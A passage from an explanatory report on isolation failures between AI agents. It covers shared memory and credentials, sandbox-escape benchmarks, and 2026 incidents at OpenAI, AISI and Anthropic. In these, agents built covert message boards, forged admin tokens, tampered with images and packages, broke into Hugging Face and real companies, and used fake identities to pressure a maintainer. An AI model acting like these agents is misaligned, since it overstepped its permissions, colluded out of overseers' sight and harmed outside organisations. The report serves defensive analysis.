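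| Login profile | Saves signing in again | The next agent starts with somebody else's logins |
| Service credential | One key is easier to manage than many | The service can't tell the runs apart |

A shared credential weakens the protection of everything else in the table. If a thousand runs present the same key, a package store can't use that key to limit each run to its own files.

### The message board at OpenAI

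Agents in separate OpenAI containers could leave files for each other in Artifactory, the package service, because many runs shared one credential for it. OpenAI's earliest record of an agent writing a file there is from 20 April 2026.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. The next day, other agents that were probing Artifactory found notes like this and added their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit any flaw to do this.

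At first, agents used the notes to ask for missing files. By 26 June, they were telling each other how to make Artifactory send requests on their behalf, and they later shared commands, results and credentials. This sharing is contamination, because an agent starting a new task could find another agent's methods in a store meant for software packages. It also undermined the cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI ran to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a flaw by itself.

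The message board reappeared on 8 July, two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, even though new runs no longer had the shared credential. Agents now wrote their messages in directory names instead of files, and they eventually developed a system for messaging each other directly, sharing files and settling their conflicts. Few people listing Lampson's channels would have thought of directory names. After the July incident, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

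Even if responders had found every note, cleaning the store may not have been enough to keep the board from returning. The model that revived it had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI found in a later review that agents in training sometimes wrote notes to shared systems as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate, and training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the model during the tests. If so, the behavior persisted partly in the model itself and would return when the model ran in a new container.

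### A trusted name and a leftover key

A container starts from an image, a saved copy of its files and programs. Artifactory kept copies of images from outside sources so that OpenAI's systems could request them by name. One of these images belonged to CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises.

From 9 July, an agent tried to tamper with this supply. It used a previously unknown flaw to make Artifactory store content from an agent-controlled account under the trusted CyberGym image's name. Any system that later requested the image by name could have received and run the agent's version. The agent was trying to get the target container in its own exercise to do so, which would have given the agent control of the target and completed the task.

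OpenAI confirmed that the agent had put an altered image in the cache but found no evidence that another workload downloaded or ran it. The weakness resembles the one AHA! found in Claude Cowork, where the software checked an image's version marker but not its contents.

The clearest case of data persisting from one run to another began on 13 July, when agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found key material from the earlier activity in the Artifactory cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read it without logging in. The agents forged a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

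Deleting the earlier containers did not remove the notes, the altered image or the key material, because they were all stored in Artifactory. Deleting the leftover files would have helped only if no agent had copied them. A stolen signing key remains useful until the operator replaces it and the service stops accepting tokens signed with it. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running in Artifactory, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

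### From one user's dataset to everyone's

After reaching the internet through Artifactory, the agents got into Hugging Face, a service that kept many customers' data. Hugging Face runs programs called workers, which open the datasets that users upload so that people can preview and search them. A worker processing one user's dataset also held Hugging Face's production credentials.

The separation between users depended on workers treating datasets only as data, but two flaws let workers follow instructions placed in a dataset. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return some of its own files, including credentials. Later that day, agents began running commands on the workers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access in several clusters.

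According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

According to the summary of Hugging Face's investigation reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed only five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with CyberGym or with ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about searches of the dataset server.

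OpenAI's examples largely match. One agent downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, and another used stolen signing material to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI also says an agent read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset with a credential it had found on the message board. So a credential that leaked from Hugging Face persisted at OpenAI, where a separate run found it and used it to read more of Hugging Face's data.

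*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the figure of five datasets is easy to misread. The figure covers only customer content, not everything the agents reached, and it probably reflects what they wanted more than what they could have taken. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test solutions, and they had little reason to open anyone else's files.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's admission that it had "wrongly provisioned" an access broker, so a single stolen credential carried administrator rights on every cluster. OpenAI says its agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged container in another. The accounts may differ because Hugging Face described what the credential permitted, while OpenAI listed what its agents did with it.

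The agents also moved some private data into public Hugging Face datasets, which they used to pass commands and results. They uploaded the 16 MB archive to one of them in encrypted pieces. One OpenAI run read output from the compromised workers in a public dataset without contacting the workers. Shutting the agents out of a worker wouldn't have removed the copies they had put elsewhere.

The agents read much more data than they changed. They modified a private source code repository and opened a draft pull request, but OpenAI said the change was never merged or released. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small programs that users host there), and said its container images and published packages were clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

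The customer-data figures are reasonably good evidence because the companies worked from different records. Hugging Face combined its own logs with some it recovered from the agents' outside base, and OpenAI had records from its research environment. But Hugging Face's reconstruction covers only the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover, so the full extent could be somewhat larger than the confirmed one.

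### When a tool server mixes up its customers

Customers can also see each other's data without an attack. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an optional tool server for AI agents in early May 2025. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside services.

Asana found a bug in the tool server on 4 June. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), the company told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other users of the server. The exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items within the user's permissions. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

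According to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana disabled its MCP server from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it, so customers had to reconnect.

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the platform had been leaking for a month, but Asana said only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" data. The figure of 1,000 customers therefore counts those whose data others might have seen, not confirmed leaks. Running an agent in a perfectly isolated container would not have reduced a customer's exposure, because the bug was in Asana's server.

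The fault can also be in a component that developers rarely think about, such as a connection pool. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT leak. The service reused open connections to its cache, and cancelling a request at the wrong moment could leave the reply in one of them. The next request to use that connection then received the previous user's reply. For nine hours, this exposed names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, even though the application's own code was correct and kept nothing between requests.

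A service can keep customers apart and still fail to separate agents that work for the same customer. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a memory service whose rules barred agents with low trust levels from reading another group's records. The service could identify each agent, but when an agent requested a record directly, the software checked only which customer it belonged to, so an agent in one group could read another group's record. At a company using such a service for both payroll and customer support, a support agent could have read payroll notes. The paper reports that after a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 repeat attempts to read another group's records failed.

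### Users who share an agent's memory

Many agents save notes so they can reuse procedures, preferences and account details in later sessions. When an agent serves a team, the operator may keep everyone's notes in one store.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a research group run experiments. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and records them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished work. According to the paper, the agent saves whatever improves its performance and has no way to tell which notes are safe to share.

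Shared notes can also cause mistakes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested whether one user's harmless instruction would spoil another user's results. They used two kinds of agent, both running on GPT-4o. One answered questions about hospital records and saved its solutions in a memory shared by all users. The other worked in a Slack workspace, where it could see everyone's full conversation history.

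The researchers wrote instructions that were reasonable for the person giving them, such as treating "last year" as the past 12 months. They then gave the agent up to three related tasks from a different user, for whom the instruction was wrong. They included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation, and ran each pair three times.

The earlier conversation changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on the two sets of hospital records, and in 57% of runs on Slack. The type of instruction also mattered. Rules for processing data, such as rounding costs, carried over in about two-thirds of the hospital runs but only 20% of the Slack runs, where the agent mostly wrote text and did few calculations.

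Yang and colleagues also had a language model remove personal preferences and local rules from each conversation before it was saved. This cut the Slack rate from 57% to 6%, but one of the hospital rates fell only from 71% to 33%. The hospital agent's memory included program code, and a rule can survive in the code after the model removes it from the text. The remaining errors were often wrong answers with nothing to alert the user.

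These rates don't measure how often contamination happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose instructions that could cause errors and paired them with tasks where errors were likely. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better. The study does show that a shared memory can make an agent less accurate even when every user is acting sensibly.

A newer study of passwords, *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), put 763 past logins from 99 users of a simulated set of apps in a single memory. In the main setup, the agent received five notes that seemed relevant to its task. For 84.7% of the apps it needed, those notes included another user's login.

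The agents rarely used other people's logins. One model acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another. To make the mistake easier, the researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%.

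This result is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The second test by So and colleagues was, by their description, a high-risk setup and not an estimate of how common the problem is. Leakage into the agent's notes was very common in their shared store, but harm depended on whether the agent also had the right login and whether the note named its owner. Adding the owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to 1. When the note named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned.

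Ordinary success tests could miss the harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed its task's official check while using another user's access. In one of these, it bought the right earbuds with somebody else's saved card.

An agent may also save private information that it wasn't looking for. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers leave personal facts in plainly named files in a project folder, such as a half-completed loan application. They then track whether the agent opens the file and whether the fact ends up in the memory it keeps for that user or for another. If the fact is saved, deleting the workspace removes the loan application but not the agent's note about it.

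Attackers can exploit the same persistence. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks that put harmful content in an agent's session history, memory or reusable skills (saved instructions for a particular job), where it takes effect during a later, unrelated request. The paper found that some agents that resisted attacks within a single request were still vulnerable to these delayed ones, and that reusable skills were the most vulnerable of the three targets.

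Turning off an agent's memory doesn't necessarily keep one run from reaching another's data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory feature. Some of the agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the experiment doesn't show that agents would come up with them unprompted.

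### Do separate profiles keep users apart?

A profile is a weak barrier because browsers and agent programs generally store each one as an ordinary folder. A browser that opens one profile uses only that profile's cookies, which is enough to separate two agents that can only click and type in their own browser windows.

An operating system normally decides who can read a file based on the user account, and several browser profiles often belong to the same account. An agent with a command line can then open another profile's folder without using the browser. Browsers encrypt some of the contents, such as saved passwords, but programs under the same account may be able to obtain the key. Some systems make this harder by checking which program is requesting the key.

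| Arrangement | Agent that can use only its own browser window | Agent that also has a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Two profiles under one operating-system account | Uses its own profile's logins | Can usually read both profiles' files |
| Two operating-system accounts without administrator rights | Uses its own profile's logins | Can't read the other profile if its folder is private |
| A container or virtual machine with one profile mounted | Uses its own profile's logins | Can read only that profile, unless it finds a route to the host |

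An escape such as SharedRoot would expose every profile under the logged-in person's account. Mounting the folder that contains all the profiles would have much the same effect, even without an escape.

None of these arrangements helps if both profiles sign in to the same online account. Both count as one user to the service, so either profile can reach anything the service stores for that account on its servers, including an agent's memory.

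A profile can also carry data from one run to the next. If an operator loads a saved profile into each new container and saves it again afterwards, the next run inherits any logins, history or altered settings. Starting each run with an empty profile and discarding it at the end avoids this, but somebody has to sign in again each time. If the developer and a colleague run their agents on a shared office computer, under one account but with separate profiles, each agent would load its own settings and logins by default, but either could use its command line to open the other's profile folder.

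## How often do agents find these routes and use them?

Either agent on the shared office computer could open the other's profile folder, but it may never have a reason to. This is the difference between an agent's capability (whether it can cross a boundary when told to try) and its propensity (how often it crosses one while doing some other task).

Neither gives the chance of an incident in ordinary use. For that, the workspace has to contain a usable route, the agent has to try it, the attempt has to work, and nothing can stop it in time. The chance for a single run is therefore a product:

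P(route exists) × P(agent tries it) × P(attempt works) × P(nothing stops it)

Each probability applies only if the earlier conditions hold. In a capability test, researchers usually plant a route, tell the agent to look for it and leave out the monitoring, so the test measures only the third factor. A propensity test measures the second, usually with a task and set-up that make the behaviour more likely than normal. Neither kind of test measures how many ordinary workspaces contain a route.

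The third factor also depends heavily on the route. At PocketOS, the agent needed only a stray token and one request, so its score on a test of difficult escapes would have been a poor predictor of what happened.

### Escaping on request

SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 exercises in which an agent tries to break out of a container. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues built it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026).

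To test escapes safely, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses. They put a short piece of text, called a flag, in the virtual machine's files, which the agent could read only by escaping the container. An agent that escaped was still inside the virtual machine, separate from the computer running the test.

The agent had a command line and, in most exercises, administrator rights inside the container. The researchers told it to escape but not which weakness they had planted. Nobody was monitoring it, so it did not need to be stealthy.

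Eight exercises involve the software that starts and configures containers, including the exposed Docker socket discussed earlier. Six involve the host's kernel or the way a container shares it. The other four involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Experts rated each exercise from 1 to 5, based on how long a specialist would need to complete it.

| Difficulty | Typical weakness | Specialist's estimated time | Best results in the original test |
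|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A careless setting, such as access to Docker or a writable host folder | Up to 30 minutes | High success rates |
| 3 | A known flaw in container software or the kernel, or a less obvious excess permission | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of attempts, by both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 4–5 | A complex known flaw that takes research or several stages to exploit | 30 minutes to 2 hours | No successes |

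Each model made five attempts at each exercise, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts overall, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so someone who wanted an agent to escape could afford to let it try many times. Models also succeeded more often when they could use more tokens.

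GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before reaching its limit in 92% of its failures, and it used wording that resembled a refusal in about 46% of its attempts. Its low score may therefore partly reflect refusals, which a capability test isn't meant to measure.

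The researchers revised the paper soon after releasing the benchmark because Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, "saturates" it. They mean that the model solved every exercise at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 attempts, and the agent's sandbox stopped responding during each of them. If the model made all 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them.

The newer models could use 100 million tokens, forty times as many as the older ones, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The paper also gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% in the main results and 56% in the update. Neither point changes the conclusion much, since the hardest exercises went from no successes to at least one each within months.

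Even a perfect score on known weaknesses wouldn't show that a model can leave a fully patched and carefully configured container. Every exercise has a documented solution, so a model may partly be remembering it. The benchmark leaves out attacks on hypervisors and doesn't measure how many real containers have these weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended company.

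Besides following the documented solutions, the models found four routes during development that the researchers hadn't intended. Two of these used default logins on the virtual machine, which suggests that a capable agent may find careless settings an operator leaves in place.

### When nobody has planted a weakness

AISI later tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Agents had to take administrative control of the network's research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost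 $168.

The models' task was easier because a configuration error let them reach protected internal services from the start, no security staff were there to respond, and they did not have to leave a disposable workspace first. The result still answers part of the objection about remembered solutions, because no documented solution existed for the models to remember.

Results on other targets are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the "elite" ones.

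In a separate project, AISI used models to look for ways a user could gain more access than they should have. One model, using less than £150 of computing, found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### AISI's 122 runs

An agent's propensity to use these routes is harder to test, because researchers have to leave it free to misbehave without asking it to. AISI's best-known evidence came from an accident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the data to an evaluation in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of information.

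AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

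None of this was an escape, because AISI had switched the internet on so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. The agents didn't try to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The study therefore measures what agents did with an open connection, not how often they would find a route that AISI hadn't opened.

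The runs in the table weren't independent, so one run in five isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) says that its model's run involved a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

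The zero in the bottom row is also weaker evidence than it looks. If agents misbehaved in nearly 7% of runs, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs. Those runs were divided among five models, so the evidence about each model is even weaker.

The instructions probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think the instructions fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even with the instructions they needed.

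AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### The September simulation

AISI next looked for this behaviour in a simulation, where an agent couldn't harm a real project. In its 28 September summary, AISI says that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

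Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had again switched off the model's cyber classifiers.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The permitted methods therefore already seemed to have failed when the agent started. This is a sensible way to study a rare behaviour, but it means 29.2% isn't the rate for an agent starting a fresh task.

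AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. The clear limits seem to have helped, but they weren't enough by themselves.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. AISI had set up an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer watching the agent could have said no, but one who had left it to run unattended might have set up a similar reply.

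AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, since the model may have noticed signs that its environment wasn't real. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a test. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

### What OpenAI found in its own runs

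After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI examined which tasks had led agents to the message board they had built in Artifactory. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the set but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

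Some of the 198 may be impossible, as the ExploitGym paper had warned. OpenAI's figures can't show which ones, because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text OpenAI let a model produce while working on a task. OpenAI let some agents produce far more than its products allow. A longer run gives an agent more chances to try something forbidden, so participation could rise even if the agent's attitude to the rules never changed. OpenAI reports that agents turned to out-of-bounds methods more often as they went on, which suggests that repeated failure matters too. But agents also tend to work longest on the tasks they can't solve, so the effects of run length and repeated failure are hard to separate.

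The model behind most of the July activity was also unusual, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so the behaviour wasn't limited to the prototype, but the prototype's rates may not apply to ordinary products.

OpenAI then built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the light, generic instructions it uses for research models with a production set-up. The production set-up combines a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) with a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools. OpenAI says this set-up can reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

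This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own test, which it designed after it knew what had gone wrong. The same is true of its finding that a second model, reviewing the agents' riskier actions before they ran, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both findings are plausible, but outside researchers would need to replicate them before an operator could rely on the numbers.

You also can't tell from a ratio how much of the problem is left. A hundredfold drop from one run in two leaves one in 200, while the same drop from one in 100 leaves one in 10,000. Even the lower rate would produce about 100 cases a day at a company whose customers start a million runs daily.

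Improvements on ExploitGym may not carry over to everyday work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares several of OpenAI's results. In a version of ExploitGym designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In realistic work settings, the two models differed only two- to threefold. In simulated Codex use, behaviour that a user would strongly object to was about half as common with Astra as with Sol.

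The post argues that OpenAI trained away the specific failures it knew about and left the underlying problem in place. Other explanations are possible, since the tests measure different behaviour. But AISI's simulation ranked the models the other way round, with Astra misbehaving more often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for presenting Astra as much better behaved in its launch announcement while leaving out the independent findings, which included the least favourable comparison.

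### Blocked goals or artificial tests?

These results could mean that an agent with a blocked goal will pursue it by any means it can find, or that the evaluators produced the behaviour by removing safeguards and setting impossible tasks. Willison leans towards the second explanation for AISI's July runs. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

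OpenAI's own numbers give this view considerable support. The message board was mainly about tasks that no model could solve, and a production set-up apparently removed most of the misbehaviour. The agents in these evaluations had also been told to attack something, and overstepping is a smaller departure from the task for an agent hacking a practice target than for one repairing a booking program.

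Agents have also crossed boundaries during much more ordinary work. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser was running with administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The training process rewarded it for completing the task, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of its training runs.

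The agents at PocketOS and in the PixelLeak case also overstepped after something blocked their routine work. No evaluator had removed the safeguards or set an impossible task in either case. But both are incident reports, and nobody counted the runs in which a blocked agent stopped and asked. Anthropic's review covers 141,006 runs, but those were evaluations too.

Agents don't always use every means available to complete a task. Investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, even though the task was hard and the agents had open internet access. GPT-5.2 often gave up when it was assigned to escape a container.

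Some incidents don't fit either explanation. In another evaluation in July, Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. According to OpenAI, the model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. It was following its instructions in an environment the evaluators had misconfigured.

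A blocked task seems to be a real cause of boundary crossing, and the test conditions made crossings more frequent and much more serious. Removing the classifiers helps explain how agents got as far as Hugging Face's production systems, but not why an agent with a spreadsheet to complete began probing Artifactory. In ordinary use, the more likely incidents are probably small steps that need little skill, such as using a key found in a file. No study here gives a reliable rate for them.

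The booking program's agent would have its vendor's normal safeguards and a task it can probably finish. But the developer could accidentally block the task, for example by supplying an expired staging password. The agent would then have an unfinished repair and access to a hosting token in the settings file. The developer can't calculate the chance that the agent would try the token, but can check beforehand whether the token works on production.

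## How can a team find the routes before an agent does?

A colleague's assurance that the token works only on staging means little until somebody checks it with the hosting company. In 2026, Anthropic and one of its testing partners relied on a similar assurance about internet access, and it was wrong.

### Evaluations that were online by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had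 built the exercises, had left it connected, and neither company had noticed.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six in which the model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

Four of the six runs came from one exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.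 An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

None of these models had to break out of anything, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make that clear. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion.

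The July count was incomplete. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a duplicate network address. After eight failed attempts to leave the task, the model attacked a machine that belonged to somebody else. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

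### What 1 in 23,500 measures

A model got into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often a boundary is misconfigured, because it leaves out runs in which the environment was connected but the model solved the exercise without looking outside.

For these evaluations, 1 in 23,500 estimates the whole four-part product given earlier. The chance that a route exists is only the first factor, and it can't be smaller than the product. The true share of connected runs among those Anthropic reviewed is therefore at least 1 in 23,500 and could be far higher.

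Configuration errors should also be counted per environment rather than per run, since one faulty environment may serve thousands of runs. Suppose a team has 20 environments, runs each 1,000 times and leaves one connected to real systems by mistake. If agents break into those systems in four runs, the break-in rate is 1 in 5,000 runs, but 1 in 20 environments was misconfigured.

The real errors were similarly concentrated, since Irregular had built all four exercises involved. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that models from Meta, like the OpenAI model described earlier, compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes "a few interactions" in which internet access was unintentionally available, and says the company has fixed the causes.

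Small configuration errors also appear to be more common than the headline rate suggests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of recent internal evaluations, which found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, so a count of break-ins would have missed all of them.

### Would a check have been enough?

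In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

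But Anthropic also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' judgement mattered only because there was an internet connection, which someone could have found by trying to open a public website. That person would have needed to try from every machine in the exercise, because a model could move from one machine to another with a different connection.

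The false statement also did harm by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

### Making an inventory

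A team can't test every possible action, so it needs a list of connections to work from. One person who knows the system can make a useful inventory in six steps:

1. List the assets, meaning anything whose loss, change or disclosure would matter. This includes backups and other people's data.
2. List every mount, credential, socket and network destination that the workspace can use, every store it shares with others, and every file that leaves it when the run ends.
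3. Record who or what acts on each item. For a folder, this means the programs that open it; for a credential, the service that accepts it.
4. Trace what each of those programs and services can do in turn, and continue until nothing new appears.
5. Test the result from inside the workspace.
6. Repeat the work whenever somebody changes the image, a permission, a shared service or the task.

Configuration files are a good place to begin the second step, but they describe what somebody intended. The team should also start a workspace and list its actual mounts, environment variables, signed-in tools and reachable addresses. Any difference between that list and the configuration files needs an explanation.

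The third step is the easiest to neglect. A team can mistake a Docker socket for an ordinary file if nobody asks which program is listening on it, or assume a shared folder is harmless if nobody asks what the editor does with its contents.

Researchers have paid little attention to mistakes in writing the rules. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 surveyed papers assumed an honest policy author, and that none dealt with errors in the policy. Even perfect enforcement of a rule doesn't help if its author forgot what a token could do.

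### Searching the inventory as a graph

Tracing all the onward permissions by eye is hard with more than a few items. A team can trace them mechanically with a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). Each node is a workspace, file, credential, program, service or asset. An edge from X to Y means that whoever controls X can read Y, change Y or cause Y to act.

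Let W be the workspace, and let R(W) be the set of everything reachable from W by following edges in their direction. An asset is exposed if it is in R(W). A route is a path through the graph from W to the asset.

The standard way to calculate R(W) is a breadth-first search, which finds everything one edge away, then everything two edges away, and so on:

```
reached = {W}
queue = [W]

while queue is not empty:
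    x = remove the first item from queue
    for each edge from x to y:
        if y is not in reached:
            add y to reached
            record that x led to y
            add y to the end of queue

return reached
```

The search adds each node to the queue at most once, so it always ends, even if some edges form a loop. If it also records what led to each node, the team can trace a route back from an exposed asset.

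Suppose the booking program's developer follows the six steps and gets mostly unwelcome answers to the open questions. The token covers the whole hosting account. The proxy forwards requests to any web address, including the hosting company's. The editor runs tasks it finds in the shared folder. The only good news is that customers' runs can read the vendor's cache but can't write to it.

| Edge | Why the developer draws it |
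|---|---|
| Workspace → token | The agent can read the settings file |
| Workspace → shared folder | The agent can write there |
| Workspace → package proxy | The agent can send it requests |
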